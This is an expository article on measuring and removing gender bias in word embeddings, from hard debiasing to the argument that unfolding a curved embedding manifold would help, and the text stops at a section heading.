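# Unfolding Word-Embedding Manifolds Before Removing Bias

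## Word embeddings, gender bias and the case for unfolding

A word embedding is a table that gives each word in a vocabulary one fixed vector, usually a list of 50 to 300 numbers. An algorithm learns the numbers from a large body of text, based only on which words occur near each other, and words with similar meanings end up with similar vectors. Programs that rank web pages or classify the tone of a review can then use the vectors instead of the words.

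Word vectors reproduce stereotypes in the text they are trained on. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied an embedding trained on Google News. Simple arithmetic on its vectors completes "man is to king as woman is to ..." with *queen*, but it also completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to ..." with *homemaker*. Their remedy, hard debiasing, finds one direction in the space along which gender varies and removes it from the vector of every word that is not gendered by definition. Words with the same stereotype still sit close together afterwards. One explanation is that the cloud of word vectors is curved, so no single direction captures gender everywhere in it. If so, the solution would be to flatten the cloud before removing the gender direction.

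### From co-occurrence to vectors

Most of the embeddings in this literature come from two algorithms, word2vec and GloVe. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) describes the skip-gram version of word2vec, which is trained to predict the words within a few places of each word in a text. Every word has two vectors, one for when it is the centre word and one for when it is a neighbour. The predicted probability of a neighbour c beside a centre word w rises with the dot product of their vectors, w · c, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries.

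An exact probability would need a sum over the whole vocabulary at every step, often 100,000 to 10 million terms. Mikolov and colleagues therefore substituted an easier task, negative sampling, in which the model has to tell the real neighbour from k words drawn at random. For each real pair, training raises the value of

log σ(w · c) + Σ log σ(−w · n),

where the sum runs over the k random words n, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Real pairs drift towards larger dot products and random pairs towards smaller ones.

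Levy and Goldberg showed in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* that the procedure behaves as if it built a table of counts, though it never does. Given enough dimensions, w · c equals PMI(w, c) − log k in the best solution. PMI, or pointwise mutual information, is the logarithm of the ratio of how often two words occur together to how often they would do so by chance. A few hundred dimensions are too few for a perfect fit, and training allows larger errors on rare pairs than on frequent ones.

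GloVe starts from the counts directly. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, motivate it with the words *ice* and *steam*. In a corpus of 6 billion words, *solid* is 8.9 times as likely to appear near *ice* as near *steam*, while for *gas* the ratio is 0.085. For *water*, which goes with both, and *fashion*, which goes with neither, the ratio is close to 1. Ratios of this kind separate the informative context words from the rest, so Pennington and colleagues wanted differences between vectors to encode them. Their model fits

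w_i · c_j + b_i + b_j ≈ log X_ij,

where X_ij is the number of times word j occurs in the context of word i and the b terms absorb how common each word is overall. The fit minimises squared error, with a weight on each pair that grows with its count and levels off at 100 co-occurrences.

Up to a constant, the dot product of *ice* − *steam* with a context word is the logarithm of the ratio in the example. Likewise, the dot product of *she* − *he* with a context word shows whether that context favours *she* or *he*, and by how much.

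Researchers usually compare two words by taking the cosine of the angle between their vectors, cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖‖v‖), where ‖u‖ is the length of u. Whatever the vectors' lengths, the cosine is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues first scale every vector to length 1, so the cosine equals the dot product.

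### Finding the gender direction

A single pair such as *man* and *woman* is a noisy guide to gender, because *man* is also a verb and an exclamation. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten pairs, including *she*–*he*, *mother*–*father* and *Mary*–*John*, using principal component analysis (PCA). PCA centres a set of points on their mean and finds the unit vector along which they spread out most, as measured by the variance of their projections onto it. This vector is the first principal component. Each later component is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to all the earlier ones.

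Bolukbasi and colleagues centre each pair of words on its own midpoint. A pair whose difference is d then supplies two points, d/2 and −d/2, and whatever the two words have in common drops out. Ordinary PCA on the ten difference vectors would instead begin by subtracting their average, which is roughly the gender direction itself. Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, prove that Bolukbasi and colleagues' method amounts to PCA on the midpoint-centred points. The first component, the unit vector g, is the gender direction.

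In the Google News embedding, g accounts for most of the variance in the ten differences, far more than the top component of ten random vectors would. The dot product w · g then serves as a measure of a word's gender association. When Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked occupations along the simpler *she*–*he* line, *homemaker*, *nurse* and *receptionist* were at the *she* end and *maestro*, *skipper* and *protege* at the *he* end. The ranking correlated moderately (0.51) with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation is.

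### Hard debiasing step by step

The method first needs a list of words to leave unchanged, since words like *grandmother* should keep their gender association. Bolukbasi and colleagues picked 218 gender-specific words with the help of dictionary definitions, then trained a classifier to find others in the full vocabulary of 3 million, bringing the list to 6,449. The method treats all other words as gender-neutral.

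Each neutral word then loses its component along g:

w′ = w − (w · g)g.

The term (w · g)g is the part of w that lies along the gender direction. Subtracting it leaves w′ at right angles to g, so the gender association of w′ is exactly zero. In the neutralise step, Bolukbasi and colleagues do this subtraction and rescale the result to length 1.

The equalise step adjusts gendered pairs such as *she* and *he*. Neutral words now have no component along g, but *nurse* could still be closer to one word in the pair, because the two may also differ in other directions. Equalising replaces the parts of the two vectors outside g with their average, ν, and gives the two words equal and opposite components along g. The pair becomes ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²)g and ν − √(1 − ‖ν‖²)g, both of length 1.

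A made-up example in three dimensions shows both steps. Let g = (1, 0, 0), with positive values on the female side.

| Word | Original vector | w · g | After hard debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.6 | (0, 1, 0) |
| receptionist | (0.6, 0.768, 0.224) | 0.6 | (0, 0.96, 0.28) |
| engineer | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −0.6 | (0, 0, 1) |
| she | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.8 | (0.75, 0.62, 0.24) |
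| he | (−0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | −0.6 | (−0.75, 0.62, 0.24) |

For *nurse*, the deletion gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) − 0.6 × (1, 0, 0) = (0, 0.8, 0), and rescaling gives (0, 1, 0). Before debiasing, the cosine of *nurse* was 0.96 with *she* and 0.15 with *he*. Neutralising alone would change these to 0.60 and 0.64, a small tilt towards *he*, and equalising then makes both 0.62. The cosine between *nurse* and *receptionist* falls only from 0.97 to 0.96, because the two words were also alike in the coordinates that the method did not remove.

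The method did well on the real embedding by its own measures. Bolukbasi and colleagues generated the 150 best analogies to *she*–*he* and asked ten crowd workers about each. The share that a majority judged stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%, and accuracy on a standard analogy test stayed at 57.0%. They also knew that associations between two gender-neutral words could reflect gender, which they called indirect bias. They estimated that gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between *receptionist* and *softball* in the original embedding. They had no ground truth for indirect bias, so they checked the improvement only by example.

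### GN-GloVe: changing the training instead

In *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018) criticized hard debiasing because it relies on a classifier to find the neutral words, so the classifier's mistakes carry over, and because it removes gender information that some fields, such as medicine, need. Their alternative, gender-neutral GloVe (GN-GloVe), trains vectors from scratch and reserves one coordinate of each for gender.

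The training objective adds two terms to GloVe's usual error. The first separates words that are male by definition from words that are female by definition in the reserved coordinate. The second penalises the squared projection of neutral words' remaining coordinates onto a gender direction. At the start of each pass through the data, the program re-estimates this direction as the average difference between paired words. A user who wants neutral vectors can drop the reserved coordinate.

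GN-GloVe removes less of the gender direction than hard debiasing. The average projection of occupation words onto the *he*–*she* line was 0.080 in ordinary GloVe, 0.052 in GN-GloVe and 0.019 after hard debiasing. But GN-GloVe is better at preserving legitimate gender information. Zhao and colleagues tested which of four word pairs best matched *he*–*she* in each embedding, where one pair was gendered by definition (*waiter*–*waitress*) and another by stereotype (*doctor*–*nurse*). The definitional pair was the best match 97.7% of the time in GN-GloVe, 84.1% in hard-debiased GloVe and 80.2% in the original. However, most of those pairs had served as seed words in training. On the 40 questions built from two unseen pairs, GN-GloVe scored 75%, hard-debiased GloVe 25% and the original 57.5%.

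For all their differences, both methods define bias as a projection onto a gender direction.

### Tools for finding what remains

Testing for leftover gender bias requires methods that do not rely on g. One is k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k group centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. It uses no labels, so if it splits supposedly neutral words into two groups that match the old male and female stereotypes, the geometry alone must separate the groups.

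A classifier, by contrast, trains on labelled examples. A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and chooses a class based on whether the total exceeds a threshold, so its boundary is always flat. A support vector machine (SVM) chooses the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes. With a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, a similarity measure that decreases with distance, an SVM can use a curved boundary to separate groups that no flat surface could.

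The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, used to look for human biases in embeddings, asks whether one set of target words leans towards one set of attribute words more than another set does. The targets X and Y might be male and female names, and the attributes A and B career and family words. Each target word w gets a score

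s(w, A, B) = mean cosine of w with A − mean cosine of w with B.

The effect size is the average score in X minus the average in Y, divided by the standard deviation of the scores across both sets; it cannot exceed 2. The test pools the targets and splits them into two equal sets in every possible way, and the p-value is the share of splits with a larger difference than the real one. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, a 2016 draft of the work by Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, reports an effect size of 1.81 with p below 0.001 for the names and the career and family words.

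*Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) points out that WEAT can confirm that a stereotype is present but cannot prove that there is none. Researchers hope for a high p-value after debiasing, but it is easy to mistake one for proof that no bias remains.

### The argument for unfolding

Du and Joseph (2020), in *MDR Cluster-Debias*, argued for flattening the word cloud before debiasing it. They combined two lines of work. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, had applied tools like these to debiased embeddings and found that the stereotypes remained. Hasan and Curry (2017), in *Word Re-Embedding via Manifold Dimensionality Retention*, had developed a way of giving word vectors new coordinates to bring them closer to human ratings of word similarity, without considering gender. Spelled out, the argument has five premises.

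1. Stereotyped words stay clustered after the gender direction is gone. Gonen and Goldberg reported this for both hard debiasing and GN-GloVe.

2. Word vectors lie on a curved manifold. A manifold is a shape that looks flat in any small enough neighbourhood, as a rolled sheet of paper does. Hasan and Curry observed that embeddings slightly understate the similarity of similar words and overstate that of distant ones, and Du and Joseph read this as a sign of curvature.

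3. That curvature is why linear deletion fails. Du and Joseph offer this as a hypothesis. A road over a hill gives a picture of how it might work. Suppose that the step from a male-stereotyped word to its female-stereotyped neighbour always follows the road eastwards. On the western slope the step leads east and up, on the eastern slope east and down. Deleting the east–west direction leaves the difference in height, so the two words remain apart on either slope.

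4. Re-embedding flattens the manifold. Hasan and Curry's procedure, manifold dimensionality retention (MDR), uses locally linear embedding, an algorithm that describes each word by its neighbours and looks for new coordinates in which the same descriptions hold. MDR keeps the number of coordinates unchanged. Du and Joseph take its effect to be an unfolding, after which straight-line distance follows distance along the manifold.

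5. Linear deletion then works better. Once the sheet is flat, "towards female" should point the same way everywhere, and removing one direction should remove much more of the stereotype. Du and Joseph tested this by deleting a single direction from re-embedded GloVe vectors and checking whether the clusters were still there.

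## The clusters that remain after debiasing

The argument for unfolding begins with an experiment by Gonen and Goldberg, who tested whether gender information remained in embeddings after others had tried to remove it. They compared the hard-debiased Google News embedding and GN-GloVe with their ordinary counterparts. From the 50,000 most frequent words and phrases, they removed any with a capital letter and any gendered by definition, such as *mother* or *queen*, which left 26,189 words for Google News and 47,698 for GN-GloVe. They labelled each word male or female by its projection onto the *he*–*she* line before debiasing.

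### Four tests for leftover gender

The first test used the 500 most male and the 500 most female words. The female list runs from *petite* and *sassy* down to *watercolors* and *diets*, and the male list from *rookie* and *burly* down to *teammates* and *knee_surgery*. K-means split the words into two groups, and the test measured how many words landed in the group that matched their label, where chance would give about 50%. In the original Google News embedding, 99.9% of the words matched, and after hard debiasing 92.5% still did. The figure was 100% for ordinary GloVe and 85.6% for GN-GloVe.

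The result also holds in Dutch. *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020) reports an accuracy of at least 99.9% in three of four embeddings, both before and after hard debiasing. In the fourth, accuracy fell from 61.1% to 60.5%.

Gonen and Goldberg's second test measures the share of male-labelled words among each word's nearest neighbours, since *nurse* is still near *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher* after debiasing. For professions, the correlation between this share and the original projection was 0.747 before hard debiasing and 0.606 after. It was 0.820 in GloVe and 0.792 in GN-GloVe.

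In the third test they ran WEAT with male and female first names on one side and three pairs of topics on the other. They chose names because both debiasing methods already deal with words like *girl* and *her*. All three associations were still significant at the usual 5% level:

| Topics | p-value, hard-debiased | p-value, GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 0 | 0.000077 |
| Mathematics and arts | 0.00016 | 0.00031 |
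| Science and arts | 0.0467 | 0.0064 |

This is the weakest of the four results. The p-values show that some association remains, but not how much debiasing reduced it. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) also identifies a flaw in WEAT. A cosine divides by the lengths of the vectors, and frequent words tend to have longer ones. A word with no gender association can therefore get a non-zero score if the male attribute words are more common than the female ones.

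The fourth test used the 5,000 most biased words, half male-biased and half female-biased. Gonen and Goldberg trained an SVM with an RBF kernel on 1,000 of them and had it predict the gender bias of the other 4,000. Its accuracy fell from 98.25% to 88.88% with hard debiasing, and from 98.65% with GloVe to 96.53% with GN-GloVe. They consider this kind of generalisation a more realistic danger than offensive analogies. A program that sorts CVs could learn from stereotyped words to favour men, even if it never saw *he* or *she*.

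### Why deletion leaves similar words together

Deleting one direction out of 300 changes most similarities very little. Take two unit vectors u and v and delete the gender direction g from both. The cosine between the results is

cos(u′, v′) = (u · v − (u · g)(v · g)) / √((1 − (u · g)²)(1 − (v · g)²)).

If two words have a cosine of 0.50 and each has a gender component of 0.2, removing those components lowers the cosine to (0.50 − 0.04)/0.96, or about 0.48. A component of 0.2 is on the high side. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average gender component of 0.08, ignoring sign, among 327 occupation words in the Google News embedding. With components of that size, the cosine would fall only to 0.497.

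Bolukbasi and colleagues use the same calculation to measure indirect bias, as the fraction of the original similarity that disappears. That fraction is about 4% in the example. It can be large when the original similarity is small, which is how their figure for *receptionist* and *softball* can reach 67%. If two words have a cosine of 0.06 and components of 0.2 each, the cosine drops to about 0.02, a loss of 65%.

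But for clusters to survive, it isn't enough that similar words stay similar. Words with opposite labels also have to stay apart, and deletion pulls them together:

| Pair | Gender components | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two female-leaning words | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Female- and male-leaning, groups differ only along g | 0.2 and −0.2 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Female- and male-leaning, groups also differ elsewhere | 0.2 and −0.2 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

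In the second row, the mixed pair becomes exactly as similar as the two female-leaning words, so the clusters disappear. They remain only in the third case, where the two groups also differ in directions other than g.

*Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (George, Chew and Needell, 2023) explains how ordinary text produces such differences. If writers tend to use both *handsome* and *engineer* for men, the two words will occur together more often than *sentimental* and *engineer* do. This happens even in sentences without a pronoun, because an engineer in the text is more likely to be a man. Making *he* and *she* equally likely beside each word therefore doesn't change how often the other words occur together.

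### What the labels measure

Gonen and Goldberg's labels come from the *he*–*she* projection in the original embedding rather than from human judgements, and the test words are those with the most extreme projections. The clustering and the SVM therefore show only that the debiased vectors still contain enough information to recover the old projection. That is a serious failing in a method meant to remove it. The results don't establish that the surviving groups are stereotypes, and few people would call *knee_surgery* or *watchdogs* a gender stereotype.

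The clustering is much weaker when people assign the gender labels. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings*, Yarrabelly, Damodaran and Su (2024) clustered 91 professions that crowd workers had rated as stereotypically male or female. K-means matched the ratings for 58.0% of them in the original vectors and 58.3% after hard debiasing, a difference well within the variation between runs. Hard debiasing did not help, but there was little clustering to remove. Their embedding came from a small corpus and was of lower quality than the published ones, and professions may group by field more than by gender. Even so, the near-perfect scores reported elsewhere are probably due in part to the choice of extreme words and to labels computed from the same vectors.

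It is also unclear what score a good method should reach. George and colleagues point out that a word's stereotype is partly predictable from its ordinary meaning, so even an unbiased embedding would show some clustering. *Engineer* and *car* both lean male, but Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues note in *It's All in the Name* (2019) that the link between them may have little to do with gender, in which case it should stay. George and colleagues give a made-up example of a partial correction, in which a text calls male engineers handsome three times as often as female ones and has twice as many male engineers as female ones. Balancing the numbers of men and women would lower by one seventh the overall rate at which engineers are called handsome.

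### Clusters do not imply curvature

Premise 1 of the argument holds, then, at least for words chosen by their original projection, but this gives little support to the claim that curvature is responsible. The boundary between two k-means clusters is the set of points equally far from both centres, so it is flat and perpendicular to the line joining them. An accuracy of 92.5% therefore means that one flat cut still separates most male-labelled words from the female-labelled ones. The labels differ along another straight direction in the debiased embedding, and a linear method could delete that direction too.

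In the picture of a road over a hill, once only height is left, female-leaning words are above their male-leaning neighbours on one slope and below them on the other, so no single cut would separate the two groups. If this simple kind of curvature were the main reason for the leftover bias, k-means should have done badly.

Gonen and Goldberg's SVM used an RBF kernel, which allows a curved boundary, but they did not train a linear classifier on the same words. Its accuracy of 88.88% therefore does not show that a curved boundary was needed. At least three explanations for the clusters would hold even in a flat space.

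### The wrong direction

Du and Joseph themselves suggest that earlier methods remove a direction that does not match the direction of the bias, which is why Cluster-Debias takes its direction from the words around *he* and *she*. This explanation does not require a manifold. A direction estimated from *mother*–*father* and *Mary*–*John* captures what those pairs share, and the difference between *receptionist* and *captain* may lie in a different direction.

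*VERB* (2021) offers some evidence that it matters which direction is deleted. It compares ways of picking the direction, using WEAT with adjectives such as *strong* and *brave* against *pretty* and *shy*. The WEAT score was 1.17 after deleting the direction found by PCA, 0.951 after deleting the direction perpendicular to a linear classifier's boundary, and 0.902 with an iterative method. Zero would mean no association, so a better direction helps but leaves most of the association in place.

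Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that deleting the direction *man* − *woman* from the vector for *doctor* can make *doctor* equally associated with both words, as if the training text had been balanced. The proof assumes that the embedding reproduces its table of co-occurrence statistics without error, and that each word's context vector is a fixed multiple of its word vector. Under these assumptions, if *doctor* is at right angles to *man* − *woman*, it has the same dot product with the context vectors of *man* and *woman*, so its entries for the two words in the reproduced table are equal.

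The guarantee covers only the pairs that define the deleted space. *Doctor* could still lean towards *policeman* over *policewoman*, because their difference need not be parallel to *man* − *woman*. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may explain the clusters. The proof also requires deleting the whole space that the differences span, which can have up to ten dimensions for ten pairs, while hard debiasing deletes only one direction.

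### Too few directions

If gender occupies several directions, the obvious remedy is to delete several. Hall Maudslay and colleagues deleted the top two principal components of the defining pairs, which together accounted for more than 70% of the variance, and also equalised 2,500 pairs of first names. These changes lowered their measure of how well clusters match gender by 11% in an embedding trained on news and by 1% in one trained on Wikipedia.

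Changing the text worked much better. In a random half of the documents, Hall Maudslay and colleagues swapped gendered words and replaced each first name with an opposite-gender name that was about as common and as gender-specific. They then trained new vectors. The clustering measure fell by 58% for news and 39% for Wikipedia, although an RBF-kernel SVM could still recover 88.9% of the labels in the Wikipedia embedding. They conclude that "gender bias is not linear in embedding space", but their experiments don't establish this, because deleting two directions from a 300-dimensional embedding leaves 298 others, and the remaining bias could be linear in those.

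Davis, Jackson and Lizotte (2019), in *Decision-Directed Data Decomposition*, went further while still using only linear methods. They trained a linear classifier to separate masculine from feminine words, deleted the direction it used from every vector, and repeated the process on what was left. Each round removes the remaining direction most useful for separating the two groups. Iterative nullspace projection, a better-known method, repeats the same steps.

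K-means accuracy for the 1,000 most biased words started at 99.8% on the smaller version of the Google News embedding. It fell to 95.9% after two directions were deleted, 87.4% after four and 74.3% after six. On the full embedding, it started at 99.98% and was 71.6%, 67.4% and 68.2% after the same numbers of deletions. Even without an unfolding step, deleting six straight directions reduced the clustering much more than hard debiasing did in Gonen and Goldberg's test.

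Davis and colleagues also report that after six deletions, an RBF-kernel SVM reached only 59.1% accuracy on the smaller embedding and 51.5% on the full one. A trained classifier should do at least as well as k-means, which still scored 74.3% on the smaller embedding, so the two tests probably used different words. The steady fall in clustering accuracy is therefore safer to rely on than the SVM scores, even though those scores look like strong evidence against a curved remainder.

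The number of directions that would need to be removed is unsettled. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) describes a 2020 argument that gender information is spread over hundreds of directions. If so, deleting them all would also remove much of the embedding's other meaning.

### Word frequency

The third explanation is that word frequency distorts the gender direction. *Double-Hard Debias* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) builds on earlier findings that common and rare words occupy different regions of an embedding, regardless of meaning. If *boy* is more common than *girl*, the difference between their vectors will reflect frequency as well as gender.

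They tested this by training GloVe twice. For the second run they duplicated sentences containing *boy*, which changed the word's frequency but not its contexts. The length of *boy* − *girl* changed by 5.8%, while the length of the untargeted *man* − *woman* changed by 1.8%. The angles between *boy* − *girl* and the other gender differences also shifted more than the other angles did. Duplicating sentences containing *daughter* had a similar effect. The distortion seems real, though a few percent is not a large change.

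Their remedy, Double-Hard Debias, deletes one extra direction before the gender direction:

1. Centre the vectors and compute their principal components.
2. Take the 500 most male and 500 most female words. For each component in turn, delete it from these words, apply hard debiasing, run k-means and record the accuracy.
3. Choose the component that gave the lowest accuracy, delete it from the whole embedding, and apply hard debiasing.

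This selected the second component in GloVe and the eighth in word2vec. The table compares the results with those of the other experiments, all of which used the 500 most biased words of each gender.

| Experiment | Embedding | Original | Hard debiasing | More directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gonen and Goldberg | word2vec | 99.9% | 92.5% | not tested |
| Davis and colleagues | word2vec, smaller version | 99.8% | not tested | 74.3% (six) |
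| Davis and colleagues | word2vec, full | 99.98% | not tested | 68.2% (six) |
| Wang and colleagues | word2vec | 99.3% | 74.3% | 52.3% (two) |
| Wang and colleagues | GloVe | 100% | 62.1% | 55.5% (two) |

An accuracy of 52.3% is close to chance, but the method picks whichever of 300 candidate components gives the best score on this same clustering test. A test that was not used to choose the component gives better evidence. Wang and colleagues trained a program to work out which person a pronoun refers to, and compared its scores on sentences that fit a stereotype with its scores on sentences that contradict it. On the harder type of sentence, the gap was 29.0 points with ordinary GloVe, 19.7 with hard debiasing and 7.7 with Double-Hard Debias. The WEAT effect size for career and family words fell from 1.81 to 1.55 with hard debiasing, but only to 1.53 with Double-Hard Debias.

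Deleting the extra component seems to help, but it is less certain that it helps because the component encodes word frequency. The selection procedure does not use frequency, and Wang and colleagues rely on earlier work to link the component to it.

The clusters in the table also vary a good deal in strength. After hard debiasing, the clustering score was 92.5% in one word2vec experiment and 74.3% in the other. One difference is that Wang and colleagues did not first scale the vectors to length 1. K-means may then split the words partly by vector length, which depends on word frequency, and a low score would not mean that gender information was gone. More generally, k-means picks up the most prominent division among the words, which may not be gender even when gender information remains. With that caveat, the GloVe score of 62.1% matters for the argument about unfolding because Du and Joseph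 also worked with GloVe, and ordinary hard debiasing may already break up most of the clustering in that embedding.

Frequency can affect the labels too. Valentini and Fernandez Slezak (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, found that skip-gram and GloVe embeddings tend to give frequent words a male bias. GloVe also tends to give rare words a female bias. The pattern persisted when they randomly shuffled the words in the text, which destroys every real association. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) shows that changing how often *he* occurs can reverse the bias ranking of words in GloVe.

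Some "male" and "female" clusters may partly be clusters of common and rare words, and deleting a gender direction would leave those in place. Matching the two groups on word frequency before clustering would be a simple check, but Gonen and Goldberg do not report doing this.

### One component for direct bias, many for associations

In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) measured how much of the bias each direction accounts for. They applied PCA to the differences between gendered pairs in GloVe, word2vec and FastText, and deleted the components individually and cumulatively. The first component held about 48% of the variance, the first five nearly 80% and the first ten over 93%.

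Deleting the first component reduced direct bias, the average size of neutral words' projections onto the gender direction, almost to zero in all three embeddings. Deleting later components made almost no further difference. WEAT scores fell more slowly, sometimes rose again with further deletions, and did not respond strongly to any single deletion. Each deletion also moved the vectors further from their original positions, and words lost more of their original neighbours.

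Direct bias collapses almost by definition, since the first component is itself an estimate of the gender direction. The WEAT result is more informative. It fits Gonen and Goldberg's finding that associations between words remain after the projection, and Kresin and colleagues conclude that these associations are spread over many dimensions.

However, they looked only along the principal components of gendered pairs. An association spread thinly over those components could still be concentrated in a few directions that the pairs do not reveal, such as those Davis and colleagues found by training classifiers. Either way, the remaining bias could lie in straight directions, so the case for unfolding needs separate evidence that the word cloud is curved.

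## Do word vectors lie on a curved manifold?

The clusters could survive debiasing even in a flat space, so premise 2 needs separate evidence about the shape of the word cloud. A manifold looks flat close up, and its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. *Formal concept analysis for evaluating intrinsic dimension of a natural language* (2023) gives the example of a sphere. Latitude and longitude locate any point on the sphere's surface, so the surface is two-dimensional even inside a space of five or ten dimensions.

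Curvature is separate from intrinsic dimension, since flat and curved sheets in a 300-dimensional space both have intrinsic dimension 2. On a curved surface, the distance along the surface, called the geodesic distance, can be longer than the straight-line distance. Two points on a circle of radius 1, separated by an angle of θ radians, are θ apart along the circle but 2 sin(θ/2) apart in a straight line. At 10 degrees, the two distances are almost equal, at 0.1745 and 0.1743. At opposite ends of the circle, they are 3.14 and 2. Straight-line distance is therefore accurate for near neighbours but underestimates geodesic distance for distant points.

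Some smooth curve passes through any finite set of points, so every vocabulary lies on some manifold. The claim that word vectors lie on a curved manifold is therefore informative only if the manifold has far fewer than 300 dimensions and bends gently. For unfolding to work exactly, the manifold must also flatten without stretching, as a rolled sheet does but a sphere does not.

### Shore, woodland, physics, proton

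Hasan and Curry's evidence comes from human ratings. In WS353, a set of 353 word pairs that people rated for similarity from 0 to 10, *shore* and *woodland* score 3.08 and *physics* and *proton* score 8.12. The GloVe cosines are 0.36 and 0.33, the reverse of the human order. After Hasan and Curry re-embedded the vectors, the cosines were 0.08 and 0.25.

Curvature would explain half of the reported pattern. A straight line that cuts across a bend makes distant words look too close. But straight lines are accurate between near neighbours, so curvature doesn't explain why an embedding would understate the similarity of close words. In the example, re-embedding lowers the cosine of *physics* and *proton* rather than raising it, and restores the order because the cosine of *shore* and *woodland* falls further.

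Ordinary noise would make cosines too low for the most similar pairs and too high for the least similar, whatever the shape of the space. Suppose the cosines and the human ratings have a roughly linear relationship and a correlation of 0.75. Pairs that people rate two standard deviations above average will then have cosines only 1.5 standard deviations above average, on average, and pairs rated two below will have cosines only 1.5 below. The same happens with any imperfect measure of similarity.

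### Word embedding as metric recovery

For a theoretical basis, Hasan and Curry turned to Hashimoto, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2016), in *Word Embeddings as Metric Recovery in Semantic Spaces*. In this theory each word i has a position x_i in a semantic space, where nearby words have similar meanings, and a text is a random walk from word to word. In the simplest version,

P(j follows i) = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖²/σ²) / Z_i,

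where σ sets the typical length of a step and Z_i makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

−log P(j follows i) = ‖x_i − x_j‖²/σ² + log Z_i.

We can therefore recover the squared distances between words, up to a constant for each word, by counting which words follow which. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that this also works for other step rules if the counts cover a large enough window of text. As in the central limit theorem, many small steps add up to a bell-shaped distribution, whatever the rule for a single step.

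GloVe in effect fits squared distances, because −‖x − c‖² = 2x · c − ‖x‖² − ‖c‖² and the constants b_i and b_j in its formula can absorb the squared lengths. If text were such a random walk, the true positions would be an optimal solution.

Running the walk on a curved surface links it to manifold learning. The walker cannot take shortcuts off the surface, and the negative logarithm of the counts then gives the squared geodesic distance. Hashimoto and colleagues tested this on 4,000 images of handwritten digits, linking each image to its 20 nearest neighbours. They generated 40,000 random walks of 200 steps and treated each walk as a sentence. A word-embedding method based on matrix factorisation then placed the images in two dimensions. On average, 68% of an image's five nearest neighbours showed the same digit, compared with 48% for PCA and 49% for Isomap, a standard manifold-learning algorithm.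 The best method, t-SNE, reached 91%.

This connection between the two fields is real, but it lends little support to premise 2. If the counts already reflect distance along the surface, then a word embedding has already unfolded it, and the vectors should lie in a flat space. A second unfolding could only repair errors, which might come from too little text or from differences between real language and a random walk. Such errors are likely, and Hashimoto and colleagues call the walk a toy model and don't intend it as a model of language, but the theory doesn't predict that the errors take the form of a bend.

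Hashimoto, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's own tests on text favour a flat space, if anything. They used co-occurrence counts to find each word's nearest neighbour, then measured how far a few words dominate as neighbours. The measure is usually between 1 and 3 for points scattered in flat space, and above 10 for hierarchies that do not fit into one. Three large corpora scored between 2.21 and 2.66. A gently curved surface would probably score in the same range as a flat one, because it is nearly flat over the distance to a single nearest neighbour. In an earlier version of the work, *Word, graph and manifold embedding from Markov processes* (2015), they note that solving analogies by adding vectors requires a flat space. Hard debiasing makes much the same assumption when it uses one gender direction for every word.

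### A linear explanation for the errors

*All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) gives a simpler explanation of why unrelated words score as too similar in embeddings, which is that word vectors are not centred on zero. In the GloVe embedding it studies, the mean of all the word vectors has length 3.15, and individual vectors have an average length of 8.30. The average dot product between two random words is therefore 3.15², or about 9.9. Dividing by 8.30² gives a typical cosine of about 0.14 between unrelated words.

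A few directions also dominate what is left after subtracting the average, and the top two largely encode how common a word is. *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) explains that the cosine of two unit vectors is a sum of products, one for each principal component, so two words with large frequency coordinates of the same sign look similar whatever they mean.

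Mu and Viswanath's remedy has two steps:

1. Subtract the average vector from every word.
2. Delete the top D principal components, where D is about one hundredth of the number of dimensions. They used two for GloVe and three for word2vec.

This improved word2vec on all seven sets of human similarity ratings and GloVe on six of them. GloVe's correlation with the ratings rose from 73.8 to 76.8 on WS353 and from 46.4 to 52.0 on a set of rare words, but fell from 77.0 to 74.4 on RG65, a small older set. The WS353 gain is about as large as the one Hasan and Curry obtained by applying manifold learning to a similar GloVe embedding.

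Subtracting a fixed vector and removing linear directions cannot straighten a curve, so none of this improvement comes from unfolding. The word vectors could still lie on a curved manifold, but disagreement with human ratings is poor evidence for that when a linear correction reduces the disagreement by a similar amount. Hasan and Curry mention the linear method as a special case that manifold learning can cover, but they do not compare their results with it.

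### How many dimensions word vectors fill

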